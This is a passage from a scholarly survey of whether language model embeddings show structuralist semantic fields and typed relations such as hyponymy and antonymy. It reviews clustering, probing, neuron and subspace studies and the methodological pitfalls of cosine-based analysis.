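s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i)).

Here a(i) is the word's mean distance from the other members of its own domain, and b(i) is its mean distance from the members of the nearest other domain. A score near 1 means that the word sits well inside its domain, and a negative score means that it lies closer to another one. The variance ratio gives a single figure for the whole set:

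R = Σₖ nₖ‖mₖ − m‖² / Σᵢ‖xᵢ − m‖²,

where nₖ is the number of words in domain k, mₖ is their mean vector and m is the mean of all the words. It is the share of the total spread that lies between domains, from 0 to 1.

A high score on either measure is weaker evidence for Trier than it looks, because a heap of near-synonyms with nothing to divide between them would score just as well. (The "fields" in two recent papers, Vartziotis (2026), in *Semantic Field Theory*, and Vartziotis (2026), in *Language as Mathematical Structure*, are fields in the physicist's sense, in which each word has an influence that spreads through the space and weakens with distance.)

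### Relations as maps

A typed network needs something separate for each relation. The usual candidate is a map

r(x) = Wx + b,

where the matrix W can rotate, stretch or flatten the vector x, and the vector b shifts the result. A map for hyponymy should take "owl" to a point near "bird". If it is reusable, it should also take "trout" to "fish", even though the researcher left trout out when fitting it. The idea is older than today's models. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) traces it to work by Paccanaro and Hinton in 2001, which used Wx alone.

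The simplest version only adds b to x, as in the parallel steps from "king" to "queen" and from "man" to "woman". This can't work for most of Lyons's relations. Antonymy is symmetric, so if adding b to "hot" gives "cold", adding it again should give "hot", which is possible only if b is zero. Hyponymy is transitive, so if adding b to "owl" gives "bird" and adding it again gives "animal", adding it just once to "owl" should also give "animal", which again requires b to be zero.

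Even the full map returns only one answer, whereas "owl" is incompatible with thousands of words. For such relations a test on pairs makes more sense, for example a score

s(x, y) = xᵀMy,

with a separate matrix M for each relation and a threshold above which the relation holds. Unlike cosine, this score can be high for "owl" and "bird" in that order and low for "bird" and "owl", provided that M is not symmetric.

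Researchers usually score a map by how often applying it makes the right word the model's top prediction. This score can be misleading because a map where W is zero and b is the vector for "bird" gives the right answer for owls, robins and every other bird, but encodes nothing about hyponymy. The test words therefore have to come from several domains. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (Christ, Csiszárik et al., 2025) adds a useful check by testing each map on the words of every other relation. Maps fitted to different relations were often interchangeable when the answers had the same property, such as gender or country. Such a map picks out a property of the word, which is closer to a domain component than to one of Lyons's relations.

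Two domains can also have similar patterns of relations even when the corresponding differences between their vectors point in different directions. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, compared words for states of water with temperatures in degrees Celsius. They subtracted one vector from another within each domain, for instance "icy water" from "boiling water" and 1 °C from 100 °C, and measured how similar these differences were to one another. They then checked whether pairs of differences ranked in the same order of similarity in both domains. In a small Gemma model the rank correlation was 0.62, although a water difference and its Celsius counterpart had an average cosine of only 0.07.

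When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels in this test, the correlation still averaged 0.31, because two differences that share an endpoint resemble each other whatever the words mean. A correlation of 0.3 with the real labels would therefore have been no better than chance.

### Similarity without borders

If there is only graded similarity, cosine should depend on how far apart two words are in meaning and on nothing else. To test this, we need a measure of distance in meaning, δ, that doesn't come from the model, such as ratings by people. We can then fit

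cos(xᵢ, xⱼ) = g(δᵢⱼ) + c·Sᵢⱼ,

where g is a smooth decreasing curve and Sᵢⱼ is 1 if the two words share a domain and 0 if they don't. Graded similarity alone implies that c is zero. Fields imply an extra jump in similarity at the border, so c is positive. Similarly, if types of relation matter, a pair of antonyms and a pair of synonyms at the same distance should differ in some systematic way.

The number of links between two words in WordNet is a convenient choice for δ, but it already includes Miller's separate hierarchies of animals, artefacts and so on. A smooth curve against that distance could therefore hide the borders that the test is meant to find.

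### Hot, cold, loud and quiet

The following vectors are invented, and no model produced them:

- hot = (3, 1, 0)
- cold = (3, −1, 0)
- loud = (0, 1, 3)
- quiet = (0, −1, 3)

Their Gram matrix has two clear blocks:

| | hot | cold | loud | quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 10 | 8 | 1 | −1 |
| cold | 8 | 10 | −1 | 1 |
| loud | 1 | −1 | 10 | 8 |
| quiet | −1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |

Every vector has a squared length of 10, so the cosine is 0.8 for "hot" and "cold" and 0.1 for "hot" and "loud". The variance ratio is 18/22, or 0.82. If distance is defined as 1 minus the cosine, every word has a silhouette score of 0.8. From these results, a researcher would report two fields, temperature and sound.

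Now suppose that she first subtracts each domain's mean, which is (3, 0, 0) for temperature and (0, 0, 3) for sound. "Hot" and "loud" both become (0, 1, 0), and "cold" and "quiet" both become (0, −1, 0). The variance ratio falls to 0 and the silhouettes to −0.5. She would now report no fields at all, only a relation of opposition that works the same way for temperature and for sound. Subtracting the mean of all four words, (1.5, 0, 1.5), gives yet another picture:

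| Cosine of | Raw | Overall mean subtracted | Domain means subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot and cold | 0.8 | 0.64 | −1 |
| hot and loud | 0.1 | −0.64 | 1 |
| hot and quiet | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |

The raw vectors encode both structures, the domain in their first and third numbers and the opposition in their second. A map that reverses the sign of the second number therefore turns "hot" into "cold" and "loud" into "quiet" without any subtraction. Preprocessing determines which structure the cosines reflect.

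Subtracting a domain's mean also determines some of the cosines. If a domain has only two words, the subtraction always leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions, so "owl" and "robin" would also get a cosine of −1. With k words whose vectors are equally long after the subtraction, the average cosine between them has to be −1/(k − 1). The −1 for "hot" and "cold" is therefore not evidence of antonymy. The cosine of 1 for "hot" and "loud" is more informative, because it means that the step from "cold" to "hot" points in the same direction as the step from "quiet" to "loud", which the subtraction can't guarantee.

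Psychologists have met the same problem with questionnaires. *semanticfa* (2026), which describes a software package for analysing them, compares "I am the life of the party" with "I don't talk a lot", which are scored in opposite directions. Their raw cosine is 0.63. It falls to −0.267 when the package subtracts the average of all 50 statements, but the paper says the transformation imposes the negative sign. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) defends the same subtraction by arguing that the average contains common features of language that inflate every similarity.

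Both are partly right. Subtracting the average forces some cosines to be negative, but doesn't determine which ones. If opposed statements regularly have lower cosines than unrelated ones, the embeddings did contain the opposition. The package can also test for this relation more directly, without subtraction, by having a second model judge whether two statements contradict each other.

### What else could produce the pattern?

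**A common direction.** Activations in a language model tend to lean the same way, whatever the text. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) describes each token's activation as

h = μ + σε,

where μ is a direction that all tokens at that layer share and σε is comparatively small random variation. Two unrelated texts then have a high cosine because both contain μ. In several Qwen models, *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions, so a cosine of 0.9 for "owl" and "robin" could mean very little. Long words make this worse. If a word has several tokens and the researcher averages them, the random parts partly cancel while μ stays, so the word moves closer to every other word.

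The obvious remedy is to subtract the mean. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), this lowered the average cosine between cluster centres in the small model Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002. Much of that drop is arithmetic, because vectors that sum to roughly zero must have similarities that roughly cancel, even if they form tight clusters. Taking the mean from a large mixed vocabulary is also safer than taking it from the words under study, as the cosine of −1 between "hot" and "quiet" shows.

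A stronger remedy, which *Compression Hacking* (2025) attributes to Mu and Viswanath, also removes the directions along which the words vary most. In the invented example, the direction of greatest variation runs from sound to temperature, so removing it deletes both fields and leaves only the opposition. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026) found that even plain centring made angles depend less on large clusters of concepts. That suited its study of local interactions, but someone looking for fields might be removing what she wants to find. A study should at least report results with and without the subtraction.

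**Word frequency.** *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (2022) found that in word2vec, GloVe and FastText, three older methods for making word vectors, randomly chosen pairs of common words had higher cosines than pairs that included rarer ones. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite error in BERT, an early transformer model, where cosine understates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgements. If the temperature words on a list are common and the bird names are rare, frequency may explain part of the gap between the two groups. Matching the groups for frequency is better than applying a standard correction, because the direction of the error varies.

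"Blackbird" and "bluebird" may be close in a vector space because they share the token "bird". Ryskina, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *From sunblock to softblock*, found that the nearest neighbours of the slang word "smol" in the model RoBERTa were spellings such as "smthin" and "smtimes" rather than words with similar meanings, such as "cute". Shared spelling can also be mistaken for a relation. Christ and colleagues report that a map for the first letter of a word also worked for superlatives, probably because "bigger" and "biggest" start like "big". One control is to remove the word being studied. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, asked 125 people to define concepts. The embeddings of their definitions still grouped by domain after the researchers deleted the word being defined.

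The structure that appears can depend on which words and relations are tested. A list with "scalding", "boiling", "icy" and "freezing" would probably form two clusters. Adding "warm", "tepid" and "cool" may fill the space between them, in which case the border came from a gap in the list. The choice of relations matters too. With 47 mostly unrelated relations, Christ and colleagues found that most maps worked best on their own relation, which looks like a typed network. With 79 relations chosen to overlap, they found blocks of interchangeable maps. Results from short lists can also depend on a single item. Cowley and colleagues tested whether words for ideas are arranged like words for food, as in "comprehend" and "digest", and at one layer their result lost significance when they dropped one of the twelve pairs.

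### Is "nest" similar to "bird"?

Birds and nests often occur together in texts, but a nest is not like a bird. *Disentangling Similarity and Relatedness in Topic Models* (2026) distinguishes taxonomic similarity, which holds between words that can often replace each other, from thematic relatedness, which holds between things with different roles in the same scene, such as a doctor and a hospital. This is close to the distinction between paradigmatic and syntagmatic relations. Cosine similarity mixes taxonomic similarity and thematic relatedness. In an example from *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026), "nurse" can be close to "mechanic" because both are occupations and close to "hospital" because nurses work there.

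Standard tests of word vectors often mix taxonomic similarity with other kinds of relatedness. SimLex-999 isolates taxonomic similarity, whereas any kind of relatedness counts in WordSim-353 and MEN. Close agreement with the human ratings in WordSim-353 therefore doesn't show whether a model groups owls with robins or with nests.

*Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) uses a test that separates them. Each trial compares a word with another from its category, with a thematic associate and with an unrelated word. For "owl" these might be "robin", "nest" and "hammer". The model passes only if

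cos(owl, robin) > cos(owl, nest) and cos(owl, robin) > cos(owl, hammer).

Guessing would succeed a third of the time. The comparison with "nest" matters most, because a model that had learned only which words occur together could easily reject "hammer".

Which result counts as evidence for fields depends on how a field is defined. Coseriu's and Lipka's definitions require "owl" to be closer to "robin" than to "nest", whereas Lehrer's broader definition would probably allow a block containing both birds and nests. A study that reports "semantic fields" in a model needs to specify which definition it uses before computing a silhouette score.

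### Looking for gaps

Some of Trier's claims have no agreed test in a vector space. The clearest example is his claim that the words of a field cover their domain without gaps. A vocabulary is a finite set of points, so nearly all of the space around them is empty, and nothing marks which empty places are meanings that a language could have named. This is a geometric version of the problem Cann raised about the boundary of a domain. Researchers have still looked for lexical gaps in three ways.

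Wittek, Darányi and colleagues (2015) cite Trier in *Monitoring Term Drift Based on Semantic Consistency in an Evolving Vector Field*. They derived word vectors from 12.8 million Amazon book reviews, without using a language model, and laid them out on a grid. They took the empty cells to represent potential meanings in the lexical gaps between words. They did not test this interpretation, but they did check whether words in the same cell were close in WordNet. In the earliest reviews, 29 per cent of the cells with three or more words passed this test, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance, which is some evidence that related words cluster on the grid.

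A more direct approach is to see where new words appear. *Where New Words Are Born* (2020) proposed that they tend to arise in sparse regions, and Ryskina and colleagues tested this again on published writing and on tweets. They counted the existing words whose cosine with a new word exceeded a threshold τ, and used

d(w, τ) = log(|N(w, τ)| + 1)

as the density around the word w, where |N(w, τ)| is that count. They compared new words such as "sitcom" with established ones of similar frequency, length and meaning, such as "cinema". The new words had fewer neighbours in both collections. If speakers do fill sparse regions, the vocabulary must have had gaps to fill, which contradicts Trier's strict claim. It would fit a weaker claim that languages tend to close their gaps over time. But a sparse region may also just be a subject that people had had little reason to discuss.

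In *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026) measured how close Korean and English emotion adjectives were to their nearest neighbours in the other language. Gap words, which have no one-word translation, tended to have more distant neighbours. Classifiers based on these distances found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones, but also flagged a fair number of words that do have one-word translations. The AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, was 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English.

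This is the most convincing of the three methods, because the other language gives independent evidence that there is a meaning to be named. But a Korean word with no English equivalent doesn't show that the English field has a gap, because English words may cover the whole domain and divide it differently.

### Do embeddings prove the structuralists right?

Embeddings can look like a working model of Saussure's idea that words get their values from one another. *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings* (Arseniev-Koehler, 2021) gives two reasons. An algorithm learns a word's vector from the words around it in texts, with no access to the things the word names. The vector is also informative only through its position relative to other vectors.

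Arseniev-Koehler argues that whether this supports structuralism depends on how we interpret the distributional hypothesis, the principle that words used in similar ways have similar meanings. On a strong reading, a word's pattern of use is its meaning, which is a structuralist claim, while on a weak reading use only correlates with meaning, whatever meaning is. Embeddings work equally well on both readings, so their success can't show which is right.

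Critics of structuralism object that meaning also depends on the world outside language. For example, someone who knows the word "recession" can recognise a recession in a chart of share prices. Arseniev-Koehler cites an experiment in which a model trained only on text placed "apple" nearest to words such as "pear" and "fruit", while a model trained on both text and sounds placed it nearest to "bite", "snack" and "chew". A word's neighbours therefore depend partly on what the model has learned from besides text.

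Another objection is that any two words define a line, so being able to draw one between opposites is no evidence that the vocabulary is organised around that opposition. Social scientists often measure gender in an embedding by drawing a line from "man" to "woman" and seeing where other words fall along it. The results of this method match people's judgements well for gender but much less well for race.

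We also can't use the structuralist argument to determine whether a model has fields or typed relations. A table of cosines is relational in Saussure's sense because every entry depends on two words, but it may contain neither fields nor typed relations. It can even lack the interdependence that Trier cared about most, since deleting "sparrow" from a finished table of embeddings doesn't move "finch" or any other word.

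## Do models group words by domain?

The most direct way to look for domains is to collect a model's vectors for many words and group them with an algorithm. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) did this in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, using about 210,000 word occurrences from news articles. They recorded the activation of each word in its sentence at each layer of BERT. Their algorithm starts with each occurrence in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. They stopped it at 1,000 groups, which they called latent concepts.

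Three annotators examined 279 groups from the last layer and judged 243 of them meaningful. Some resemble lexical fields, such as the separate groups for land, sea and flying animals. Others are not based on a domain. One consists of superlatives ending in "-est", and another of hyphenated adjectives. A third contains "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", a grouping Coseriu would have attributed to people's ideas about women rather than to the structure of the vocabulary.

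"Meaningful" was a low bar, since any shared linguistic property counted, even the same opening letters. Dalvi and colleagues therefore also compared all 1,000 groups with existing classifications. A group matched a classification if at least 90 per cent of its words had the same label, and it could match several:

| Classification | Matching groups out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
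| Capitalisation | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| Grammatical categories (CCG) | 87 |
| WordNet | 39 |
| Shared letter sequences | 20 |

The WordNet figure probably understates the role of meaning, because news articles contain many names that WordNet lacks, and the annotators found groups as specific as baseball players and places in Germany. Even so, a latent concept in this sense is often a group of words that share a part of speech or a spelling pattern.

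Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, switched to k-means, a faster algorithm. It places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. They tested it with 600 clusters on versions of BERT that they trained further to label parts of speech. The share of clusters that matched a part of speech rose from 47.8 per cent with the old algorithm to 60.2 per cent with k-means. The median cluster also grew from 275 words to 319, although both algorithms grouped the same vectors. The extra training had already pulled the vectors towards the labels, so this is more a comparison of algorithms than a finding about BERT. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, still define concepts as meaningful groups of words,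 but in most of the research they survey, a language model writes descriptions of neurons or dictionary features.

Clusters also appear in the fixed embeddings, before the model processes any context. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) lists 67 clusters that reflect meaning. One contains words for body parts, another words for family members, and a third contains "medication", "pharmaceutical", "chemicals" and "bacteria". These four words share a topic without naming kinds of one thing, so the cluster would fit Lehrer's broad definition of a field but not Lipka's.

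### Clusters without gaps

A clustering algorithm returns clusters even when the data has no natural groups. For example, k-means with two clusters splits the whole numbers from 1 to 100 into 1 to 50 and 51 to 100, with a variance ratio of 0.75 and a mean silhouette of 0.62. These scores would be respectable for two lexical fields, even though the numbers are evenly spaced.

Clusters that match independently drawn-up categories are better evidence, but they can match even without a gap between the domains. If we ran k-means on the home addresses of everyone in Europe, the clusters would partly match the countries, even though people live right up to most of the borders. To show a gap, researchers have to find fewer vectors between domains than smooth data would produce, or a drop in similarity at the border that differences in meaning don't explain.

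Dalvi and colleagues tried to determine the number of clusters from the data, using the silhouette and the "elbow" method, which looks for the point after which additional clusters stop helping much. Neither gave reliable results, so they chose 1,000 clusters to avoid having many very large or very small groups. These methods should have worked better if BERT's vectors fell into clearly separated groups. But their failure is only weak evidence against such separation, because they can also fail when groups are nested inside larger groups.

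### Do the clusters match human categories?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with human categories from three psychological studies of the 1970s, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories such as furniture, birds and clothing. They ran k-means on each model's vectors, with k set to the number of human categories, and used adjusted mutual information (AMI) to measure how well the clusters matched those categories. AMI averages 0 for groupings that agree only by chance and is 1 for identical ones.

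The average was about 0.45 for the fixed embeddings and 0.55 for the activations at each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. Word2vec and GloVe also scored about as well as recent models, so grouping by category may need little more than statistics about which words occur together.

K-means alone wouldn't produce scores this high. In the model OLMo-7B, AMI rose from almost 0 to about 0.45 during the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, so the agreement depends on what the model has learned. But setting k to the number of human categories gives the algorithm part of the answer. The scores show that members of a human category tend to lie in the same region, but they don't show whether anything separates that region from the next.

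The psychologists had also asked people how typical each item was of its category. People consider a robin a typical bird, and the data include "bat" as a very poor example. If categories have a centre and a periphery, as Lipka thought fields might, "robin" should be nearer the centre. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine between each item and the name of its category, and correlated it with the human ratings. The rank correlation for the fixed embeddings was 0.38 in BERT but below 0.15 in most models that generate text. It was generally weaker still at the layers with the best clusters. They conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of their internal structure.

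This conclusion assumes that the vector for "bird" lies at the centre of the vectors for individual birds. It may not, because "bird" appears in different sentences from "robin" and "owl", and a general term can resemble its members less than they resemble each other. Distance from the average of the individual birds' vectors would be a better measure of typicality.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models compress meaning more aggressively than people do. For each grouping, they add the information needed to identify an item from its cluster to the spread within clusters. The models' clusters have a lower total than the human categories. However, k-means chooses clusters to make the spread small, which was not people's aim in choosing their categories. The comparison therefore favours the models' clusters, and is weaker evidence of how people and models differ than the typicality ratings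 are.

### Are words closer within a domain than across domains?

We can avoid clustering by fixing the domains beforehand. In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) grouped 40 properties into ten domains, with "hot", for example, in the same domain as "warm" and "cold". Each property has six sentences in each of five languages. Some are close translations, while others express the property independently, such as "the object is hot" and "It has a very high temperature". If a model organises meaning by domain, sentences about the same property should be closest together on average, sentences about different properties in the same domain should be farther apart, and sentences from different domains should be farthest apart.

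Godoy Ortiz averaged the activations over each sentence and looked for this order at every layer of four models with about three to five billion parameters. With plain cosines, it appeared at two layers of Gemma 4 and nowhere else. It became much more common after Godoy Ortiz removed the directions along which the sentences varied most:

| Model | Directions removed | Layers with the expected order |
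|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 8 | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 5 | 76% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5 | 19% |

Removing the main direction destroyed the fields in the invented example of "hot", "cold", "loud" and "quiet". Here it had the opposite effect, because the sentences were in five languages and the main directions mostly encoded which language a sentence was in. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) takes the milder step of subtracting the average vector before comparing words. That might not have been enough for these sentences, since in every model the order became more common only after at least four directions were removed.

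The result also depends on the measure of distance. Godoy Ortiz repeated the comparison with Mahalanobis distance, which rescales the main directions so that those along which the sentences vary more don't count for more. At most layers, close translations were still nearest to each other. But independently worded sentences about the same property were now farther apart than sentences from different domains. There is no neutral way to choose between these measures, so the claim that the model groups sentences by domain holds only under some of them.

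Even where the expected order holds, graded similarity alone could explain it. "Hot" is closer in meaning to "warm" than to a word about price or size, so a model with no domains would put the three averages in the same order. Fields also imply an extra jump in similarity at the border, which Godoy Ortiz did not test for.

### Shared neurons and neighbouring features

A model might also group words by domain by processing them with the same parts of its network. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, looked for the "expert neurons" of a concept in three Pythia models. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and it counts as an expert on dogs if its activation distinguishes sentences about dogs from other sentences well enough. The test used 400 sentences about the concept and 1,000 about other concepts, all written by another language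 model.

They chose ten domains with four members each. For the animals, they took the neurons that were experts on "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" alike, and counted how many were also experts on "animal". For comparison, they paired "animal" with four random concepts, and with the members of a randomly chosen domain, such as "sock", "shirt", "jeans" and "jacket". In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the results for four of the domains were:

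| General term | Own members | Random concepts | Members of a random domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 42% | 1% | 8% |
| occupation | 32% | 3% | 6% |
| vehicle | 74% | 6% | 15% |
| sport | 76% | 9% | 13% |

The domains clearly matter, since few of the neurons common to even a coherent set of clothes were experts on "animal". But more than half the neurons common to the four animals were not experts on "animal" either. All four are mammals with four legs, so some of these neurons may respond to mammals, or to fur. The bird probe has the same difficulty. Some neurons may also respond to scenes. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that a sentence about cats may also mention dogs, so a neuron that responds to household pets would look like an expert on both.

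They also measured the overlap between the expert neurons of pairs of concepts. Pairs within a domain tended to overlap more, and two members, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle", overlapped more than either did with the general term "vehicle". This supports the doubt about measuring typicality by closeness to the word "bird". Across 1,000 pairs from MEN, the overlap had a rank correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, close to the 0.84 correlation between people's ratings. This is a strong result for graded similarity, but it is less helpful in deciding whether there are fields, because MEN's ratings cover any kind of relatedness and a correlation over a continuous scale doesn't test for borders between fields.

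Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for larger regions among the roughly 16,000 features of a sparse autoencoder for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They first grouped features that tended to be active in the same stretch of 256 tokens, without using the features' directions. Then they tested whether features from the same group also pointed in similar directions.

When Li and colleagues divided the features into two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. When they used three groups, the prose split roughly into one group for chat and dialogue and another for scientific papers. Groupings based on the features' directions matched groupings based on joint activity 954 standard deviations better than shuffled labels did. A classifier could also predict a feature's group from its direction 74 standard deviations better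 than it could from random directions.

Numbers like 954 rule out chance, but they measure how certain the link is, not how strong it is. With 16,000 features, even a modest link can be many standard deviations from chance. The regions are also much broader than lexical fields. A group for code and mathematics corresponds to a type of document, and it would include features for punctuation and variable names as well as word meanings. The finding is that features active together lie near each other. The borders between groups come from the algorithm, and the researchers chose how many groups it would produce.

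Li and colleagues come closer to testing for gaps by comparing the whole set of features with a Gaussian cloud, which is smooth and has no clumps. They calculate how much more ordered the features are than a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, and conclude that the features are strongly clustered. But a Gaussian is the least ordered shape with a given spread, so any other shape would look clustered by this measure, even a box evenly filled with points. They also describe the middle layers as especially clustered, with reduced "clustering entropy", although by their definition more clustering should increase this quantity.

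Neighbouring features may be pieces of something continuous. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), if models represent continuous shapes the way populations of neurons in the brain do, we should expect many features to cover each shape like tiles. For temperature, a dictionary might then contain neighbouring features for icy, cool and warm things. These would look like members of a field, but the borders between them would come from the dictionary, and a larger dictionary might split the same range into more pieces.

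### Does each domain have its own directions?

A model that keeps places apart from animals might still arrange both in the same way, using the same directions, as in the invented example of temperature and sound. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) investigated whether real models do this. Park and colleagues, who describe categories as polytopes, had studied hierarchies only in the unembeddings and only for single tokens. Sakata and colleagues also studied intermediate layers and names of more than one token.

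The study used hierarchies from five domains: locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. One chain runs from Tokyo to Japan, Eastern Asia and Asia, and another from dolphin to Cetacea and mammal. For each level of each domain, the study fitted a map of the form Wx + b from the activation of the lower term to that of its parent at a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the maps went from layer 12 to layer 21. Running a map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction for things that are part of Japan.

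To test these directions, they fitted the maps on some branches, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and used others, such as Asia and Africa, for the test. They included only items whose parent the model already knew. There were two measures:

- **Decoding.** The direction with the largest inner product with an item's activation should belong to the item's parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gave the right parent 75 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent when the researchers shuffled the parents.
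- **Steering.** Subtracting the direction for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" and adding the one for "part of Germany" should make the model favour Germany over France. Such edits succeeded in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 0.14 per cent for random directions of the same length.

Sakata and colleagues then applied maps fitted on one domain to another. Decoding often still worked, but steering succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. The directions that the maps read from also overlapped less between domains than within a domain. The researchers conclude that each domain has its own subspace, a limited set of directions within the full space. In Llama 3.1 8B, decoding and steering both worked best when the maps used roughly 150 to 250 of the 4,096 directions.

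In another comparison, they fitted a single map on a mixture of all five domains. The evidence for separate domains is weaker here, especially outside Llama 3.1 8B:

| Model | Steering success, one map for all domains | Steering success, one map per domain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 51% |
| Qwen3 8B | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen3 14B | 31% | 35% |

This doesn't refute the claim about subspaces, because a single matrix can capture several of them. A map fitted on both places and animals can learn the directions for both, whereas fitting only on animals provides no data for learning those for places. But it does leave the transfer test and the comparison of directions as the main evidence for separate subspaces.

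If the claim is right, domains differ both in the component their members share and in the directions that distinguish those members from one another. Subtracting each domain's average would therefore not make places and animals look alike.

But the domains are unusual examples of fields. Most of the items are names of particular places, people and companies, or terms from scientific classifications. Tokyo, for example, is part of Japan, not a kind of Japan. Coseriu would have said that these hierarchies classify things rather than word meanings, which makes them poor evidence about everyday words such as "cup" and "mug".

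### What do the distances of 1.88 and 4.87 mean?

Sakata and colleagues also report that the subspaces have similar internal shapes. They compared the shapes using persistent homology, a method that describes the shape of a set of points without matching them to another set. They couldn't compare the shapes point by point because a word in one domain, such as Tokyo, has no counterpart in another, such as animals.

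Persistent homology places a ball around each point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls touch, they link the points into groups, and the groups merge until only one is left. The linked balls may also form a ring around an empty space, which fills in later. The method records the radius of the balls at each of these events. For points at 0, 1, 10 and 11 on a line, two mergers happen at a radius of 0.5 and the last at 4.5. If the four points were evenly spaced, all the mergers would happen at the same radius. The Wasserstein distance between two such records is, roughly, the least total change needed to turn one into the other, so sets with similar shapes have a small distance.

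In Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance was 1.88 between two of the five domains and 4.87 between a domain and a baseline. One baseline was a set of random vectors, and the other four were sets of nouns from programming questions, business reviews, film reviews and the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English. By this measure, the hierarchical domains resemble one another more than they resemble sets of ordinary nouns.

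The baselines make the result hard to interpret, though. The domain points are directions for parent concepts, which the researchers obtained by running the fitted maps backwards, averaging over examples and scaling each result to length 1. The noun points are activations taken directly from the model. The two sets of points could therefore differ in shape because of the processing, even if hierarchies have no shape of their own. A better baseline would be a set of parent concepts with randomly reassigned children, put through the same steps.

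Persistent homology could also help find gaps between groups of words. In the example with four points, the long interval between 0.5 and 4.5 shows that there are two separate groups. If the bird vectors merged into one group early, the fish vectors into another, and the two groups joined only much later, that would be evidence of a border that no clustering algorithm had imposed. Sakata and colleagues use the records to compare whole domains and don't look for such intervals within them.

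### Do the members of a group limit one another?

For Trier, the words in a field had to belong to the same domain and also limit one another's meanings. Words can lie in the same region of a model's space without meeting the second condition, as near-synonyms such as "wealthy" and "rich" probably do.

K-means makes any set of vectors look like a field in Trier's sense. It puts every word in exactly one cluster, as in the jigsaw puzzle comparison that Trier later rejected. The border between two clusters runs halfway between their centres. If you remove one centre, the neighbouring clusters divide its words, much as "denken" and "glauben" would divide the content of "meinen". But the algorithm does the same with the numbers from 1 to 100, so this behaviour is not evidence about the model that produced the vectors.

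Methods that allow concepts to overlap find a lot of overlap. The same neuron can be an expert on "dog", "cat" and "animal", but sharing neurons doesn't imply that dogs are not cats. This overlap fits Trier's later picture of stars whose rays reach in between one another, but it is equally consistent with words that don't influence one another. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher would have to add or remove a word and see whether the meanings of its neighbours change, as Trier did when he compared the German words for knowledge in 1200 and 1300.

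## Do models encode specific relations such as hyponymy and antonymy?

Words in the same domain can be related in many different ways, and cosine similarity can't identify which relation holds. It gives "owl" and "bird" the same score in either order, so it can't show that an owl is a kind of bird and not the reverse. A cosine of 0.8 could also belong to two synonyms, two antonyms, or a part and its whole. To find out whether a model encodes these relations, we have to measure something other than the angle between two word vectors.

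One option is a score that depends on the order of the words. Henderson (2017), in *Learning Word Embeddings for Hyponymy with Entailment-Based Distributional Semantics*, built one for simple word embeddings. Each number in a vector stands for a feature, such as being alive, and gives the odds that the word tells us the feature is present. "Cat" entails "animal" if "cat" tells us everything that "animal" does. For a word with vector Y and a possible general term with vector X, the score is

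σ(−Y) · log σ(−X),

where σ turns each number into a probability. The score falls when X implies a feature that Y lacks, but not when Y implies a feature that X lacks.

Henderson tested the embeddings on pairs of nouns. Half were true pairs such as "cat" and "animal", and the rest were reversed pairs, pairs with other relations and random pairs, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The best embeddings reached 69.6 per cent without labelled examples and 86.0 per cent with a linear map trained on pairs of other words. Ordinary word2vec embeddings reached 84.6 per cent with a similar map, so they already contained most of the information about direction, which cosine can't measure.

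### A general concept plus a refinement

In their 2025 paper on hierarchies, Park and colleagues begin with two requirements for a vector that represents "animal". Adding it to a model's final activation should make animal words more probable as the next token, but it shouldn't change the odds of a bird word against a mammal word. A vector that changed those odds would be a mixture of "animal" and something more specific.

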